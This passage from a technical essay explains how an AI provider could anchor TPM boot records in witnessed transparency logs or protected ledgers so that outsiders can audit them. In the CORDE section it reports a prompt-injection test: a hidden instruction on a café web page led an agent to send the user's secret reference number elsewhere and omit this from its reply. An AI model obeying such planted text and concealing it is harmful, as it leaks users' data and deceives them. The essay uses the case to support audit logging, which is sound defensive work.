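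The check for repeated nonces also works only if an honest verifier chose them. An operator that runs the verifier can request 24 quotes from an approved server within a few minutes, using a different nonce each time and moving the TPM's clock forward an hour between requests, then file them as a day of hourly checks. No nonce repeats and every clock reading is higher than the last. The clock is left a day ahead, and any real reboot still raises the reset count, but an auditor needs at least one independently dated reading to notice the clock error.

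Durable attestation therefore suits an organisation that trusts its own verifier and wants to detect forged records in its archive. To satisfy customers who distrust it, an operator would also have to store a hash of each boot's quote and event log outside its control soon after the boot, and include an unpredictable value from an outside source in each nonce. The 1,000-server provider would add only 12,000 entries a year, so volume is a poor reason to omit them. Keylime's setting for a time-stamping service could show the latest date by which a record must have existed, but an operator that keeps the timestamp in its own files can delete it along with the record.

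### System Transparency and reproducible builds

*Runtime transparency* (Strömberg, 2024) lists Keylime and System Transparency among related designs. System Transparency, from the VPN company Mullvad, is meant for physical servers. It logs the software that a server is allowed to run, before the server runs it. Measured boot then shows an outsider which of the logged packages started. With two releases a month, the log grows by 24 entries a year, regardless of the number of servers.

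A hash in a log identifies a package but does not reveal what the package does. People can review source code, but servers run binaries compiled from it, and a provider could publish harmless source while deploying a binary built from something else. A reproducible build lets reviewers detect this. *System Transparency* (Strömberg, 2019) defines it as compiling source code so that the same source always gives a bit-for-bit identical result. A reviewer can then read the source, compile it, hash the result and compare the hash with the one in the log. Mullvad says that since version 2025.2 of its Android app, anyone can verify in this way that the installed app comes from the published code.

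Ordinary builds often fail this test because the compiler or packaging tool inserts the time or a folder name, or adds files in an arbitrary order, and removing these differences takes work. *Attestable builds* (2025) notes that reproducible builds also need independent parties to keep rebuilding the software and comparing the results. The paper instead proposes running the build in a sandbox inside a trusted execution environment, an area of a processor that the rest of the machine cannot tamper with. The hardware can then attest that a given binary came from a given snapshot of the source. Existing projects need few changes, but reviewers have to trust the processor's maker instead of repeating the build themselves.

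In Strömberg's design, staff put a server into service through a recorded procedure, which he compares to the ceremonies in which organisations generate important signing keys. They write firmware to the boot chip along with at least two public keys, the owner's and the log's. Ideally, an independent organisation runs the log. Staff also record the TPM's key so that auditors can tie the key to that machine. On its blog, System Transparency suggests having several independent witnesses attend and publish a logbook.

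At each start, the firmware checks the next stage against the owner's key, to confirm that the owner approved the package, and against the log's key, to confirm that the package is in the log. The package must not allow interactive access, such as remote login through SSH, because an administrator could then change how the server handles data without creating a new package. Without that access, the provider could add a program that copies prompts only by building a new package and submitting it to the log, where anyone could find it.

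With this enforcement, a boot that nobody quoted could have run only a package in the log, whereas on an ordinary server it could have run anything. But the outsider has to believe that the enforcing firmware was in place during that boot. The operator has physical access and might have temporarily replaced the firmware, and quotes taken after it was restored would look normal. Strömberg relies on tamper detection in the server's casing to expose this, so the claim about past boots depends partly on the hardware and on the people who set it up.

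The log of packages also doesn't record which server ran which package on which day. An old release with a known flaw stays in the log, and a server that checks only for a log entry will accept it. An example policy in *boot-transparency* (2026), a software library for checking log proofs before a kernel starts, addresses this by requiring a kernel above a minimum version. The policy also requires signatures from two parties, and a bootloader can check the log proof without a network connection. But the library's January 2026 version carries a warning that the code is incomplete and does not work.

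System Transparency's deployment has also lagged behind its design. In 2023, OSFC's *Towards authentication of transparent systems* reported that Mullvad was using the system in production but that it had "a long way to go" to meet its design goals. Mullvad describes diskless servers whose bootloader, stboot, downloads an operating-system package and checks that the company's staff signed it. The server then waits for an authorised member of staff to provision it, and the package's hash cannot cover what that person adds. Neither Mullvad's description of the start-up nor System Transparency's documentation for stboot mentions a check against a log. *Introducing Sigsum* (Strömberg, 2021) announced that the logging part had become a separate project, Sigsum. A staff signature shows who approved a package, but without the log check the company could sign a second package that outsiders never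 see.

The choice of registers affects what an outsider can check. Stboot originally put all its measurements into PCR 8. In *Use multiple PCR for stboot measurements*, Michaelis proposed measuring the package into PCR 12 and the rules for accepting packages, including the root signing key, into PCR 13. If those rules required a log entry, a customer could use PCR 13 to confirm that the server was enforcing the requirement, even if the customer didn't recognise the exact package.

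### Matching the records to the claim

A provider should start with the claim it wants outsiders to believe and ask how that claim could be false while every check still passed. It then needs to anchor whatever record would expose the falsehood. The table applies this rule to claims an AI service provider might make.

| Claim | Records to anchor | What else the claim needs |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone received the same approved software | Releases and reference values | Customer software that rejects unlogged releases |
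| The approved software stores no prompts | Releases | Source code that reviewers have read, and a reproducible or attestable build |
| This server runs an approved release now | Releases and reference values | A live quote with the outsider's nonce, and a key tied to the server |
| This server ran release R on 12 May | Releases, key link, and the boot's quote and event log | A nonce containing an outside value from that day |
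| That boot met the policy then in force | The records for the previous claim, plus the policy | Access to the policy's text |
| No server ran anything else from July to September | Releases, all key links and every boot's quote and event log | A rule that denies model keys or customer data to unrecorded boots |
| The provider acted promptly on failures | Verdicts, policies, and the quotes and event logs behind them | Independent evidence of when each server stopped serving customers |

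According to the System Transparency blog, a provider that only wants to check its own servers doesn't need to publish the operating-system package, because a hash is enough for the provider to satisfy itself that nothing else could run.

The hospital that was promised prompt-free servers from 1 July needs much more evidence. A release log would show only that a suitable build existed by that date, and a live quote in October would show only that one server was running it at that moment. To prove that it had kept the promise since 1 July, the provider would have had to register every server's keys and begin lodging boot records by that date. It cannot create those records in October, so it has to decide in advance what it will want to prove.

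## Building an append-only record its keeper cannot quietly rewrite

A boot record filed on 1 July helps the hospital in October only if the party keeping it could not have replaced it in August. The hospital could ask for a copy of every record on the day the provider makes it, but every other customer would have to do the same, and future customers would have no copies of earlier records. A transparency log, which is an append-only public list, solves most of this problem by summarising the whole list in one hash. Anyone who keeps that hash can later check that the log has only gained entries since.

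### A tree of hashes

The summary hash comes from a Merkle tree. The log hashes each entry, then hashes the results in neighbouring pairs, repeating the pairing until a single value, the root, is left. Many logs follow the rules of Certificate Transparency, which the Internet Engineering Task Force has standardised for public logs of website certificates.

We can reuse the toy hash function from the PCR example, where H(x, y) is the remainder when 17x + 5y + 3 is divided by 101. Suppose a log has eight entries whose hashes are 31 through 38.

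| Level | Values, with the entries they cover |
|---|---|
| Entry hashes | 31, 32, 33, 34, 35, 36, 37, 38 |
| Pairs | 84 (1–2), 27 (3–4), 71 (5–6), 14 (7–8) |
| Fours | 51 (1–4), 68 (5–8) |
| Root | 99 (1–8) |

An inclusion proof shows that a particular entry is in the tree. For entry 3, the log supplies the hashes 34, 84 and 68. The reader already has the entry and its hash, 33, and computes H(33, 34) = 27, then H(84, 27) = 51, then H(51, 68) = 99. The result matches the root, so the entry is in the log.

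Each doubling of the log adds only one hash to the proof. The provider with 1,000 servers, which submits 12,000 boot records a year, would need at most 14 hashes (448 bytes with SHA-256) to prove that any one of them is in the year's log. A proof would need at most 34 hashes if the log held the 16 billion quotes a year that Keylime could produce at its default polling rate.

A consistency proof shows that a newer tree contains everything in an older one. Suppose a reader noted the root when the log had six entries. At that time the right half of the tree held only entries 5 and 6, so the root was H(51, 71) = 13. When the log reaches eight entries, it proves that 99 extends 13 by supplying 51, 71 and 14. The reader makes two checks:

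- H(51, 71) = 13, the old root.
- H(71, 14) = 68 and H(51, 68) = 99, the new root.

Both roots contain the same 51 and 71, which between them cover the first six entries, so none of those entries has changed.

Suppose the log's keeper replaces entry 3 after the reader has noted the old root, 13. The entry's hash changes from 33 to 41, so the value for entries 3 and 4 becomes 62, the value for entries 1 to 4 becomes 24, and the new root changes from 99 to 44. The keeper has to convince the reader that the log with root 44 extends the log with root 13. If the keeper supplies the original 51, 71 and 14, the reader gets the old root right but calculates 99 for the new one. If the keeper supplies 24, 71 and 14, the reader gets 44 for the new root but 59 for the old one. With a secure hash function, nobody can find three other values that pass both checks.

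A simple chain, in which each entry contains the hash of the one before it, also exposes changes. But checking an old entry against the latest hash means working through every entry after it, and the last entry is weakly protected because no later entry contains its hash. Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026), in *Agent Flight Recorder*, built a log of AI agents' actions and tampered with it at ten positions among 10,000 events. A chain alone detected edits and deletions at every position except the last event. When they also put every 100 events into a Merkle tree, the recorder detected tampering at all ten.

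### Checkpoints and receipts

The log publishes signed checkpoints so that readers can verify which log a root came from. Each checkpoint contains the log's name, the number of entries and the root. A receipt is a signed proof that a record is in the log. It gives the record's position, the size of the tree and the hashes needed to compute the root from the record. IETF's *COSE Receipts* (2026) defines a standard format for receipts, which can also carry consistency proofs.

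An auditor can check a receipt without contacting the log, so a receipt from 1 July remains usable in October even if the log is unreachable. In *Building a Transparent Keyserver*, Valsorda adds a log to a service that looks up people's encryption keys, and describes the log's proofs as large signatures that software can check offline with the log's public key.

Certificate Transparency logs may first return only a signed promise to add the entry. Sigsum's *System Transparency Logging*, an early version of that project's design, drops such promises and has the submitter wait for an inclusion proof. This is better for boot records because, if the log's operator never adds the entry, a promise lets the provider show that it tried to submit the record, but the record is still missing from the public log.

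Sigsum's entries are also small. According to a poster by Möller of the Swedish company Glasklar Teknik, each takes 128 bytes, made up of a 32-byte checksum, a 32-byte hash of the signer's public key and a 64-byte signature. A year of the provider's boot records would come to about 1.5 megabytes, which an auditor can easily download. The auditor has to read the entire log to find every record of server 7 because, as Valsorda notes, an inclusion proof does not show that an entry is the latest one on its subject.

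### Roles and rules in the SCITT architecture

In March 2026 the IETF published a general standard for such logs, RFC 9943, the SCITT (Supply Chain Integrity, Transparency and Trust) architecture. Birkholz, Delignat-Lavaud and colleagues (2026), in *An Architecture for Trustworthy and Transparent Digital Supply Chains*, treat Certificate Transparency as one instance of it. They wrote it with software releases in mind, but the same roles fit boot records because a log can record a statement without interpreting its content.

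| Role | Task | Who might do it for the hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Issuer | Signs a statement | The AI provider, signing the hash of a quote and its event log |
| Client | Submits the statement | The provider's submission program |
| Transparency service | Applies its policy, adds the statement to the log and issues a receipt | An outside company |
| Relying party | Checks the statement and receipt before acting on them | The hospital |
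| Auditor | Checks the log as a whole | An audit firm or regulator |

The transparency service must check the issuer's signature against a list of trusted keys and certificate authorities. Any further conditions form its registration policy. A policy for boot records might require each statement to come from a named provider and identify a server. The standard requires an explicit policy even if the service sets no further conditions.

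The log's operator may change the policy or the trusted list at any time, but must register both in the log and apply the latest registered version. The operator must also give auditors enough information to repeat the checks on every entry. If the operator quietly relaxed its rules for one provider, an auditor repeating the checks would find entries that the published policy should have excluded.

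Birkholz and colleagues say that registration proves only that the issuer produced the statement. They add that issuers can withhold statements or submit them selectively, and propose that relying parties reject any statement without a receipt from a service they trust. This doesn't address an unlogged boot, which still requires a key server that refuses to give the machine its keys.

The standard also lets a service whose signing key has been stolen roll its log back to a point before the theft and issue new receipts from there. This is a reasonable way to recover, but it can remove genuine entries along with forged ones. It also gives a dishonest service an excuse for dropping inconvenient records. Providers should keep what they submitted so they can resubmit it, and at least one outside party should keep a copy of the entries.

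RFC 9943 requires everyone to see the same ordered list, but lets whoever builds the service choose the method, which can be trusted hardware, agreement among several machines or cryptographic evidence. A customer therefore cannot learn from a supplier's claim to follow the standard how the supplier prevents people from seeing conflicting versions of the log.

### Two histories from one log

A consistency proof protects only a reader who kept an earlier checkpoint. Suppose the keeper in the worked example maintains both eight-entry trees, the original with root 99 and the altered one with root 44. The keeper shows the original to the regulator, who noted the root 13 when the log had six entries, and the altered tree to the hospital, which is checking the log for the first time and has no earlier checkpoint. Both readers get valid signatures and inclusion proofs. If the keeper extends the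 two trees separately, both readers will also get valid consistency proofs from then on.

This is a split view. Bindschaedler and colleagues tested it by recording a second version of an agent's log from each of ten points. Neither the chain nor the Merkle trees revealed any of the ten, because each version was internally consistent. The verifier detected all ten by comparing them with roots that the original recorder had already stored externally.

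Readers can check for a split view by comparing checkpoints. If the hospital and the regulator each hold a signed checkpoint for eight entries and the roots differ, the two signatures together prove misconduct to anyone. If the checkpoints differ in size, they can ask the log's keeper for a consistency proof between the two. A refusal would be suspicious, though the keeper might claim a technical fault.

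In practice, the hospital and the regulator may not know of each other, and the keeper decides which tree each of them sees. Comparing checkpoints also reveals who deals with which provider. Even if they compare, the hospital may have already sent its patients' data by the time they discover that the keeper showed them different trees.

### Witnesses

A witness is an independent party that makes the comparison before readers accept a checkpoint. It co-signs a log's checkpoint only if the checkpoint extends the history the witness has already seen. Readers ignore any checkpoint without enough witness signatures.

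In the example, a witness has stored the checkpoint with six entries and root 13. The log sends a new checkpoint with eight entries and root 99, along with the proof 51, 71, 14. The witness makes the two checks, signs the new checkpoint, and replaces the old one with it. When the log later sends a checkpoint with eight entries and root 44, the witness refuses to sign it because no proof can connect it to the stored checkpoint.

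Valsorda points out that a witness stores only the latest checkpoint of each log and receives a short proof with each request, so it is practical to run one free of charge. In his keyserver, waiting for witnesses' signatures adds less than a second.

Witnesses ensure that the log's monitor and the customers see the same list of entries. They do not read the entries, so they cannot tell whether a boot record is true, whether one is missing, or whether a release stores prompts. Someone still has to monitor the log. Witnesses also do not keep the entries, so if the log disappears, they have only its root hash and cannot recover the entries from it.

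A log's keeper can also hide recent entries from a monitor by repeatedly sending it an old, validly signed checkpoint. The first version of Valsorda's program did not detect this. He suggests checking the times in the witnesses' signatures, which takes 15 more lines of code. Those times also give each boot record a latest possible date, as far as the witnesses' clocks can be trusted.

### How many witnesses must sign

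Suppose there are n witnesses and readers accept a checkpoint signed by any k of them. Two conflicting checkpoints need 2k signatures from only n witnesses, so at least 2k − n witnesses must sign both. An honest witness never signs conflicting checkpoints, so the log's keeper must corrupt at least 2k − n witnesses to get both accepted. With seven witnesses and five required signatures, that is three witnesses.

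| Witnesses (n) | Signatures required (k) | Witnesses that can be offline (n − k) | Witnesses that must sign both histories |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 7 | 3 | 4 | 0 |
| 7 | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| 7 | 5 | 2 | 3 |
| 7 | 6 | 1 | 5 |

If a checkpoint needs signatures from only three of seven witnesses, the log's keeper can show one history to three witnesses and a different one to three others, and get both signed even if every witness is honest. Requiring more signatures gives better protection, but then it takes fewer offline witnesses to stop the keeper from publishing a valid checkpoint.

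Customers and monitors don't have to require the same number of signatures. If customers accept any a of n signatures and monitors require b, the two sets share at least a + b − n witnesses. In Valsorda's example, customers accept signatures from any three of ten witnesses, so monitors must regularly see signatures from at least eight to guarantee one witness in common. A provider with seven witnesses could let customers accept three signatures immediately while monitors collected all seven by the end of the day. A lasting split view would still require three corrupt witnesses, but a temporary one could go unnoticed until that evening.

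If clients and monitors both accept signatures from any two of three witnesses, a log needs only one corrupt witness to show them different histories. Valsorda writes that clients are protected unless a quorum of witnesses colludes with the log, which holds if monitors collect every witness's signature. The default policy for his own keyserver requires two of three witnesses, run by Google's TrustFabric team, Mullvad and Geomys. Geomys is Valsorda's company, and it also runs the log. It could show TrustFabric one history and Mullvad another, then sign both itself. This hardly matters in a demonstration, but an AI provider should not count its own witness, or a contractor's, towards the quorum.

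Several witnesses controlled by one organisation should likewise count as one. Transparency.dev's *can i get a witness network* acknowledges this limitation in ArmoredWitness, an earlier network of dedicated devices for which TrustFabric was the only accountable operator, and calls for more independent witness operators.

### Witness networks in 2026

The Witness Network keeps public lists of logs that participating witnesses load automatically, so a log's operator no longer needs a private arrangement with each witness. Valsorda registered his keyserver by adding three lines to one of these lists. One of those lines sets a limit of 1,440 requests a day, or one a minute.

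A single witness has enough capacity for thousands of logs. IPng Networks' *Certificate Transparency* describes a witness that the company has tested with 600 requests a second and 50,000 logs. At its normal limit of 100 requests a second, it could sign for 6,000 logs once a minute each.

Reliability is less settled. IPng Networks labels its two working witnesses as testing and staging, runs them on a best-effort basis, and gives no launch date for a production witness. Google offers development and staging witnesses and is still preparing its production one, though it invites log operators to discuss a service agreement. Geomys' *The Navigli Staging Witness* warns of likely bugs and says that faults do not page anyone. A provider that needed five signatures before a server could start work would depend on volunteers to respond at any hour, unless it paid for a more reliable service.

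Not every large log has witnesses. Keylime's durable attestation can use Rekor, a redesigned version of which is now generally available. The first public log for that version opened in October 2025, and Sigstore promised witnessing "soon" in *Rekor v2 GA*. Operators should confirm that their Rekor log now has witnesses, because without them readers have to compare checkpoints themselves or trust Sigstore.

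Rekor's redesign has other consequences for boot records. An upload takes a few seconds because the log handles entries in batches. The log returns an inclusion proof, which Sigstore tells users to keep with the signed item. It no longer returns a signed time, which now comes from a separate service. Sigstore plans to periodically freeze the log and replace it with a new one at a new address. It has also removed most entry types, so an operator using Keylime's 2023 design should check that it can still write to the new version. Sigstore's availability target for the original public instance is 99.5%, which would allow almost 44 hours of interruption a year. Some AI infrastructure software already uses the new version by default, including NVIDIA's AICR, according to the company's *Rekor v2 Signing*.

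Witnessing may become more dependable as website certificates adopt it. The IETF draft *Merkle Tree Certificates* (2025) describes a certificate made up of the issuer's signature, an inclusion proof, and signatures from outside co-signers, which check the issuer's log and may keep a copy of it. Clements (2026) announced in *Chrome MTC Testing and Validation Trust Store* that Chrome would take applications for test co-signers from July 2026. If browsers come to depend on co-signers, the organisations that run them will have to keep them available around the clock. Any copies they keep would also preserve the log's entries, which cannot be recovered from witnesses that store only a root.

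### A ledger inside protected hardware

A log can also prevent split views without witnesses by using a trusted execution environment. The keeper runs the log's software in a confidential virtual machine, which prevents the keeper from altering the program or the latest state. Readers use attestation to confirm that the expected software is running. The keeper then cannot produce two histories unless the software itself allows it.

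In *Enforcing Accountable Disclosure in Confidential AI*, Shiina, Takahashi and colleagues (2026) describe a gap in this reasoning that they found while building CORDE, a system for AI agents that handle private data. The agent runs in one confidential virtual machine. Before it sends anything derived from a user's data to the provider or a third party, it must record the exact contents, the recipient and the reason in a ledger that runs in separate confidential virtual machines. The user can read these records later. The provider operates both the agent and the ledger.

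The provider could start two ledgers with identical, approved software, have the AI service write to one, and show users the other, which lacks the embarrassing records. The AI service and both ledgers would pass attestation, and every signature would be valid. Attestation identifies the software but can't distinguish between two copies of the same program.

CORDE's answer is to give each ledger an identity and bind the AI service to it:

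1. When a ledger first starts, it generates a key pair inside the protected environment. The private key never leaves, and the public key identifies that ledger.
2. Each copy of the AI service starts with a fixed ledger key and a fixed measurement of the ledger's software. It connects only to a ledger that matches both.
3. Before sending any data, the user attests the AI service and checks that it is bound to the expected ledger key.
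4. When the user later asks for records, the answer must carry signatures that lead back to the same key.

A user also needs to know that the list is complete. The ledger numbers each user's records consecutively. When the user asks for them, the ledger signs the user's nonce together with the latest number. If that number is 40, the user must receive 40 valid records, and will notice if whoever delivers them leaves one out.

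The provider could load a saved conversation into a new copy of the AI service bound to a different ledger and disclose its contents while the user was offline. To prevent this, the ledger holds the key that decrypts conversations and releases it only to an approved copy bound to that same ledger.

Shiina and colleagues showed why such records are useful. A user gave the agent a secret reference number and later asked for a café's opening hours. The café's web page contained a hidden instruction to send the number to another address and not to mention it. The agent complied, and its reply gave only the opening hours. The ledger entry for the outgoing request contained the number, so the user could see that the agent had sent it.

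The test of CORDE's overhead used the 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on an NVIDIA H100 GPU in Microsoft's cloud, with a ledger of three small machines. The agent carried out 723 tasks from AppWorld, a benchmark that simulates services such as Amazon and Spotify, once with CORDE and once without the ledger.

| Measure | Without the ledger | With CORDE |
|---|---|---|
| Average time per task | 153.66 s | 154.34 s |
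| Tasks completed correctly | 96 of 723 | 96 of 723 |
| Tool calls per task | 18.54 | 18.54 |
| Time to record one disclosure | – | 43 ms |

The average task took 0.44% longer. The model's requests, tool calls and final answers matched in every pair of runs, so the difference can be attributed to CORDE. Recording itself took 0.80 seconds per task. The percentage is small partly because the model was slow, taking about eight seconds for every tool call. If it ran ten times faster and the recording time stayed the same, the overhead would be around 5%. Even that would be trivial for boot records, since the ledger, at its peak of about 880 records a second, could process the 1,000-server provider's annual total in 14 seconds.

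The team also tested the mechanism. All 13,402 tool requests that arrived at the simulated services matched a ledger record one to one. When the researchers made the ledger fail, the agent sent nothing out. The checking software rejected altered records, missing records, replayed answers and records from another ledger, and the connection was blocked when the ledger's key was unexpected. These tests are good evidence that the design works, but not a proof. Users still have to trust the chip makers, a review of both programs, and several components that the automated code check skips.

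CORDE does not specify how users learn the right ledger key, though Shiina and colleagues suggest publishing it through a separate transparency log. Separate ledgers for each customer would be acceptable for private disclosures, because a customer needs only the records about its own data. But the regulator and the customers need the same list of a provider's releases and boot records. If the provider gave them different keys, each group would correctly verify a different ledger, which would recreate the split view. The key therefore has to appear where everyone can see it.

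The ledger can also be lost. Its keys and latest state exist only in the memory of the protected machines, so if too many crash together, CORDE cannot recover the ledger from its stored files. A new ledger has a new key, so the old records no longer verify. CORDE's designers assume that a provider would not cause this deliberately because users would notice the error, but concede that users may be unable to tell it from an accident. This is a serious weakness for a boot record that an auditor may want a year later, so the provider should deposit copies of the ledger's signed records elsewhere as it goes along.

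### Choosing an anchor

The simplest arrangement is a log run by a single outside company, such as the one Cloudflare keeps for WhatsApp. The AI provider can't rewrite the log alone, but readers must trust that the company will not help the provider, give in to pressure or lose control of its signing key. SCITT lets the provider register the same statement with several services and attach all the receipts. If customers insist on receipts from two unrelated companies, both would have to cooperate to hide the record.

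A trusted timestamp would date the hospital's record, but the issuing authority publishes no list of its timestamps. An auditor therefore cannot use the timestamp to discover a deleted record or a second set of reference values.

Bindschaedler and colleagues argue that a public blockchain is the only anchor that works between parties who have not agreed on an intermediary in advance. They stored one 32-byte root for every 100 events and measured the fees in units of computation on a test network. At the prices they assumed, anchoring 100,000 events would cost $6,885 on Ethereum and $2.30 on a layer-2 network, which processes transactions more cheaply and settles them on Ethereum. At the same prices, the AI provider could anchor one root a day for about $2,500 a year on Ethereum, or less than a dollar a year on the layer-2 network. With daily anchoring, the provider could still change a record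 for up to a day before the next root is stored.

The paper's argument goes a little too far. Readers still need to know which blockchain account and contract belong to the provider, and the design relies on the provider to publish that separately. A provider that gave the regulator one account and its customers another could show them different records (a split view) even on a sound blockchain. The chain also stores only roots, so somebody has to keep the records themselves. The paper compares the anchors by argument, without experiments that run a transparency log or timestamp service alongside its own system.

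A regulator that holds copies of the records, rather than just their hashes, still has the contents after the provider has deleted them. If it receives each record promptly, it can also date the record. However, customers see only what the regulator chooses to publish, and a breach at the regulator would expose detailed descriptions of the provider's systems. A regulator that wanted less responsibility could hold only the hashes, or act as a witness.

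| Anchor | What outsiders have to trust | Delay | Cost | Who learns what |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Witnessed public log | Too few corrupt witnesses to sign both histories | Under a second for witnesses, and up to a few seconds for the log | Often free, but guaranteed service may need a contract | Everyone sees hashes and when they arrived |
| Log run by one outside company | The company and its signing key | A few seconds at Rekor | Free or a contract | The company sees each submission, and the public whatever it publishes |
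| Ledger inside protected hardware | The chip maker, the ledger's code and the published ledger key | 43 ms in CORDE's test | Three small cloud machines in CORDE's test, plus code review | Contents stay encrypted, and each reader can be limited to certain records |
| Trusted timestamp | The authority's clock and signing key | One request | Low | The authority sees a hash |
| Public blockchain | The chain and the published account | Until the next batch is final | $2.30 to $6,885 per 1,000 batches | Everyone sees roots and when they arrived |
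| Regulator-held copy | The regulator's honesty and security | One transfer | Storage and staff | The regulator sees the records, and the public may see nothing |

An outsider could still use the hashes in a public log to count the provider's restarts, or to notice a burst of them after a security announcement. Plain hashes of server names would also let anyone who guessed the names track individual machines. Valsorda had the same problem with email addresses and used a verifiable random function, a kind of hash that only the holder of a secret key can compute but anyone can check with the public key. Each server's name would have exactly one such value, so once an auditor had it, the provider could not hide some of that server's entries under a different label, as it could if it chose a random number for each entry.

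The anchors can be combined cheaply. The 1,000-server provider could record its releases, policies, key links and boot hashes in one witnessed log, with an auditor keeping a full copy of the entries. It could also publish the log's latest checkpoint on a blockchain once a day, from an account named in the log's first entry. A corrupt group of witnesses could then maintain a second history for at most a day before it conflicted with a checkpoint that anyone can look up. Until production witnesses are available, the daily checkpoint would also limit the damage if the staging witnesses went offline or lost their data.

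## Recording each boot, from power-on to receipt

The 1,000-server provider now has a witnessed log and must record every boot in it before the server handles a model or a customer's data. Each record passes through several people and programs before it reaches the log. *Evidence Tampering and Chain of Custody in Layered Attestations* (2024) compares attestation with a criminal investigation, in which a chain of custody limits who could be responsible if the evidence presented differs from the evidence collected. Designers using its approach ask which components had an opportunity to tamper, and whether a different design would remove that opportunity. The table applies these questions to the recording procedure. The salted hash in step 6 is a hash of the record together with a random number.

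| Step | Who could cheat, and how |
|---|---|
| 1. Enrol the machine and its keys | Staff could register a TPM that sits in a different machine |
| 2. Boot the machine | Anyone who controls the first code could send the TPM false measurements |
| 3. Obtain a nonce | The operator could use a value that it knew in advance |
| 4. Request the quote | Software on the server could pass the request to a clean server |
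| 5. Bundle the quote, event log and machine identifier | The collecting program could attach the wrong log or identifier |
| 6. Commit to the bundle with a salted hash | The operator could later claim to have lost the salt |
| 7. Submit the hash | The operator could hold it back, or the log's keeper could ignore it |
| 8. Store the receipt | The operator could keep the receipt and delete the bundle |
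| 9. Release model keys or admit traffic | Whoever runs the key server could skip the check |

### From enrolment to quote

Each machine is enrolled once. A certificate authority runs the challenge that ties the attestation key to the endorsement key, and the provider logs the pair with a server identifier and the current reset count. The authority also needs to know that the machine's evidence is recent. In the IETF draft *Freshness for Evidence in CSRs* (2026), the machine first requests a nonce, which the verifier can supply through the authority, and then sends its evidence with the certificate request. None of this shows which computer the TPM is in, so the provider also needs a platform certificate or an outside observer at the installation.

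The machine then boots until it has a network connection, still without model keys or customer data. The program that collects the record has to be part of the measured software, so that a verifier can tell if someone replaced it.

The nonce has to include an outside value that neither the operator nor its verifier could have known early. The server can fetch the log's latest checkpoint and compute:

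nonce = SHA-256(checkpoint with witness signatures, previous record's hash, fresh public key)

The witness signatures matter because an operator could compute a quiet log's next root in advance by choosing what to submit, but couldn't compute a witness's signature without the witness's key. The server generates the fresh key pair in memory at each start, and the key server later encrypts the model key to it. A provider cannot take a quote during an approved boot, restart into other software and then collect the model key, because the restart destroys the private key.

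If altered software forwards the nonce to a clean server, that server signs the quote with its own attestation key, which the enrolment record lists under a different machine. The verifier can rely on this check only if enrolment matched each key to the right machine.

The verifier also has to check the nonce, a step that is easy to overlook. *A Challenge-Nonce Freshness Gap in Project Veraison's TPM Reference Schemes* (2026) describes a verifier component that checked a quote's signature and PCR digest but never its nonce, so it accepted a byte-for-byte copy of an old quote. After a patch exposed the nonce and a short policy compared it with the expected value, the verifier rejected the same copy.

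### Dating a quote from both sides

A checkpoint in the nonce gives the earliest time the TPM could have signed the quote, and the receipt gives the latest.

| Time | Event | Source of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 08:59:50 | Witnesses sign a checkpoint, which server 7 uses in its last quote before restarting | Witnesses |
| 09:00:00 | Server 7 restarts, and its reset count goes from 41 to 42 | Provider |
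| 09:02:01 | Witnesses sign a checkpoint with 52,140 entries | Witnesses |
| 09:02:04 | The TPM signs a quote with that checkpoint in its nonce | Provider |
| 09:02:05 | The server submits the record's hash | Provider |
| 09:02:11 | Witnesses sign a checkpoint with 52,163 entries, including the record as entry 52,151 | Witnesses |
| 09:02:12 | The server stores its receipt and asks for the model key | Provider |

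An auditor who trusts none of the provider's timestamps can still tell that the quote was made between 09:02:01 and 09:02:11, because the nonce contains signatures that did not exist before 09:02:01 and the log held the record's hash by 09:02:11.

The restart itself has a wider window. *On reporting of the time of attestation measurements* (2015) warns that a nonce dates the quote but not the measurements in it, and proposes dating those with the TPM's tick counter. The log can also be used to bound the restart time. Server 7's earlier quote has reset count 41 and cannot predate 08:59:50, while the new one has reset count 42 and existed by 09:02:11, so the restart happened within those 2 minutes and 21 seconds. Without a last quote before shutdown, the auditor would have to use the previous hourly one.

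The times come from the witnesses' clocks. *tlog cosignature* defines a format in which each witness includes a time in its signature and attests that the checkpoint was the largest consistent one it had seen by then. Giulio (2025), a participant on Sigsum's mailing list, suggests taking the median, on the assumption that most witnesses are honest. The median then falls within the range of the honest witnesses' times. For example, if three of five witnesses report about 09:02:11 and two report 03:00, the median is about 09:02:11.

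The provider must keep the first receipt. Anyone can request a new inclusion proof later, but it comes with a newer checkpoint. A proof fetched in October shows only that the record existed by October, unless somebody archived a checkpoint from the day of the boot.

The hash in the log must also cover the quote's signature. Santesson commented to an IETF working group that a timestamp inside signed data doesn't prove when the signature was made, and that validators should rely on a timestamp that covers the signature. In the boot record, the checkpoint inside the quote sets the earliest time the quote could have been signed, and the log entry over the signed quote sets the latest.

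### Earlier versions of the idea

In reply to Giulio in October 2025, Niels Möller suggested fetching a witnessed checkpoint before submitting an item. If the item's position in the log is higher than the checkpoint's size, the log did not yet include the item when the checkpoint was made. Möller cautioned that this limits only when the item was submitted, since the data could be much older. For a TPM quote, putting the checkpoint into the nonce removes that uncertainty.

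Fuchs, Birkholz and colleagues (2022), in *Time-Based Uni-Directional Attestation*, set out an earlier and fuller scheme, TUDA, which brackets an outside timestamp between two readings of the TPM's clock:

1. The TPM signs its clock reading, say 500,000 milliseconds.
2. A time-stamping authority signs a hash of that reading together with the time, 09:00:00.
3. The TPM signs a hash of the authority's reply with a new reading, 500,400.

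At 09:00:00 the clock therefore stood somewhere between the two readings. If a later quote has the reading 800,000, the TPM signed it between 299.6 and 300 seconds after 09:00:00, or almost exactly 09:05. The machine can make many quotes from one synchronisation, so TUDA suits devices that are often offline. But the result depends on the TPM's clock. If it ran 15% slow, as the Trusted Computing Group allows, the true time would be about 09:05:53. The owner can also move the clock forward, so TUDA has the machine follow a quote with another signed reading to show that nobody did. A server that is online anyway can put a new checkpoint in every nonce instead of relying on the clock. The TUDA draft expired in January 2023.

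*Epoch Markers* (Birkholz, Fossati and colleagues, 2026), an active IETF draft, describes a service called an Epoch Bell that sends the same marker to many machines, which can use it as the nonce in a TPM quote. Sharing a marker is convenient for a fleet of, say, 1,000 servers. The draft recommends tying each use of the marker to the machine's identity, which is done here by giving each machine its own attestation key.

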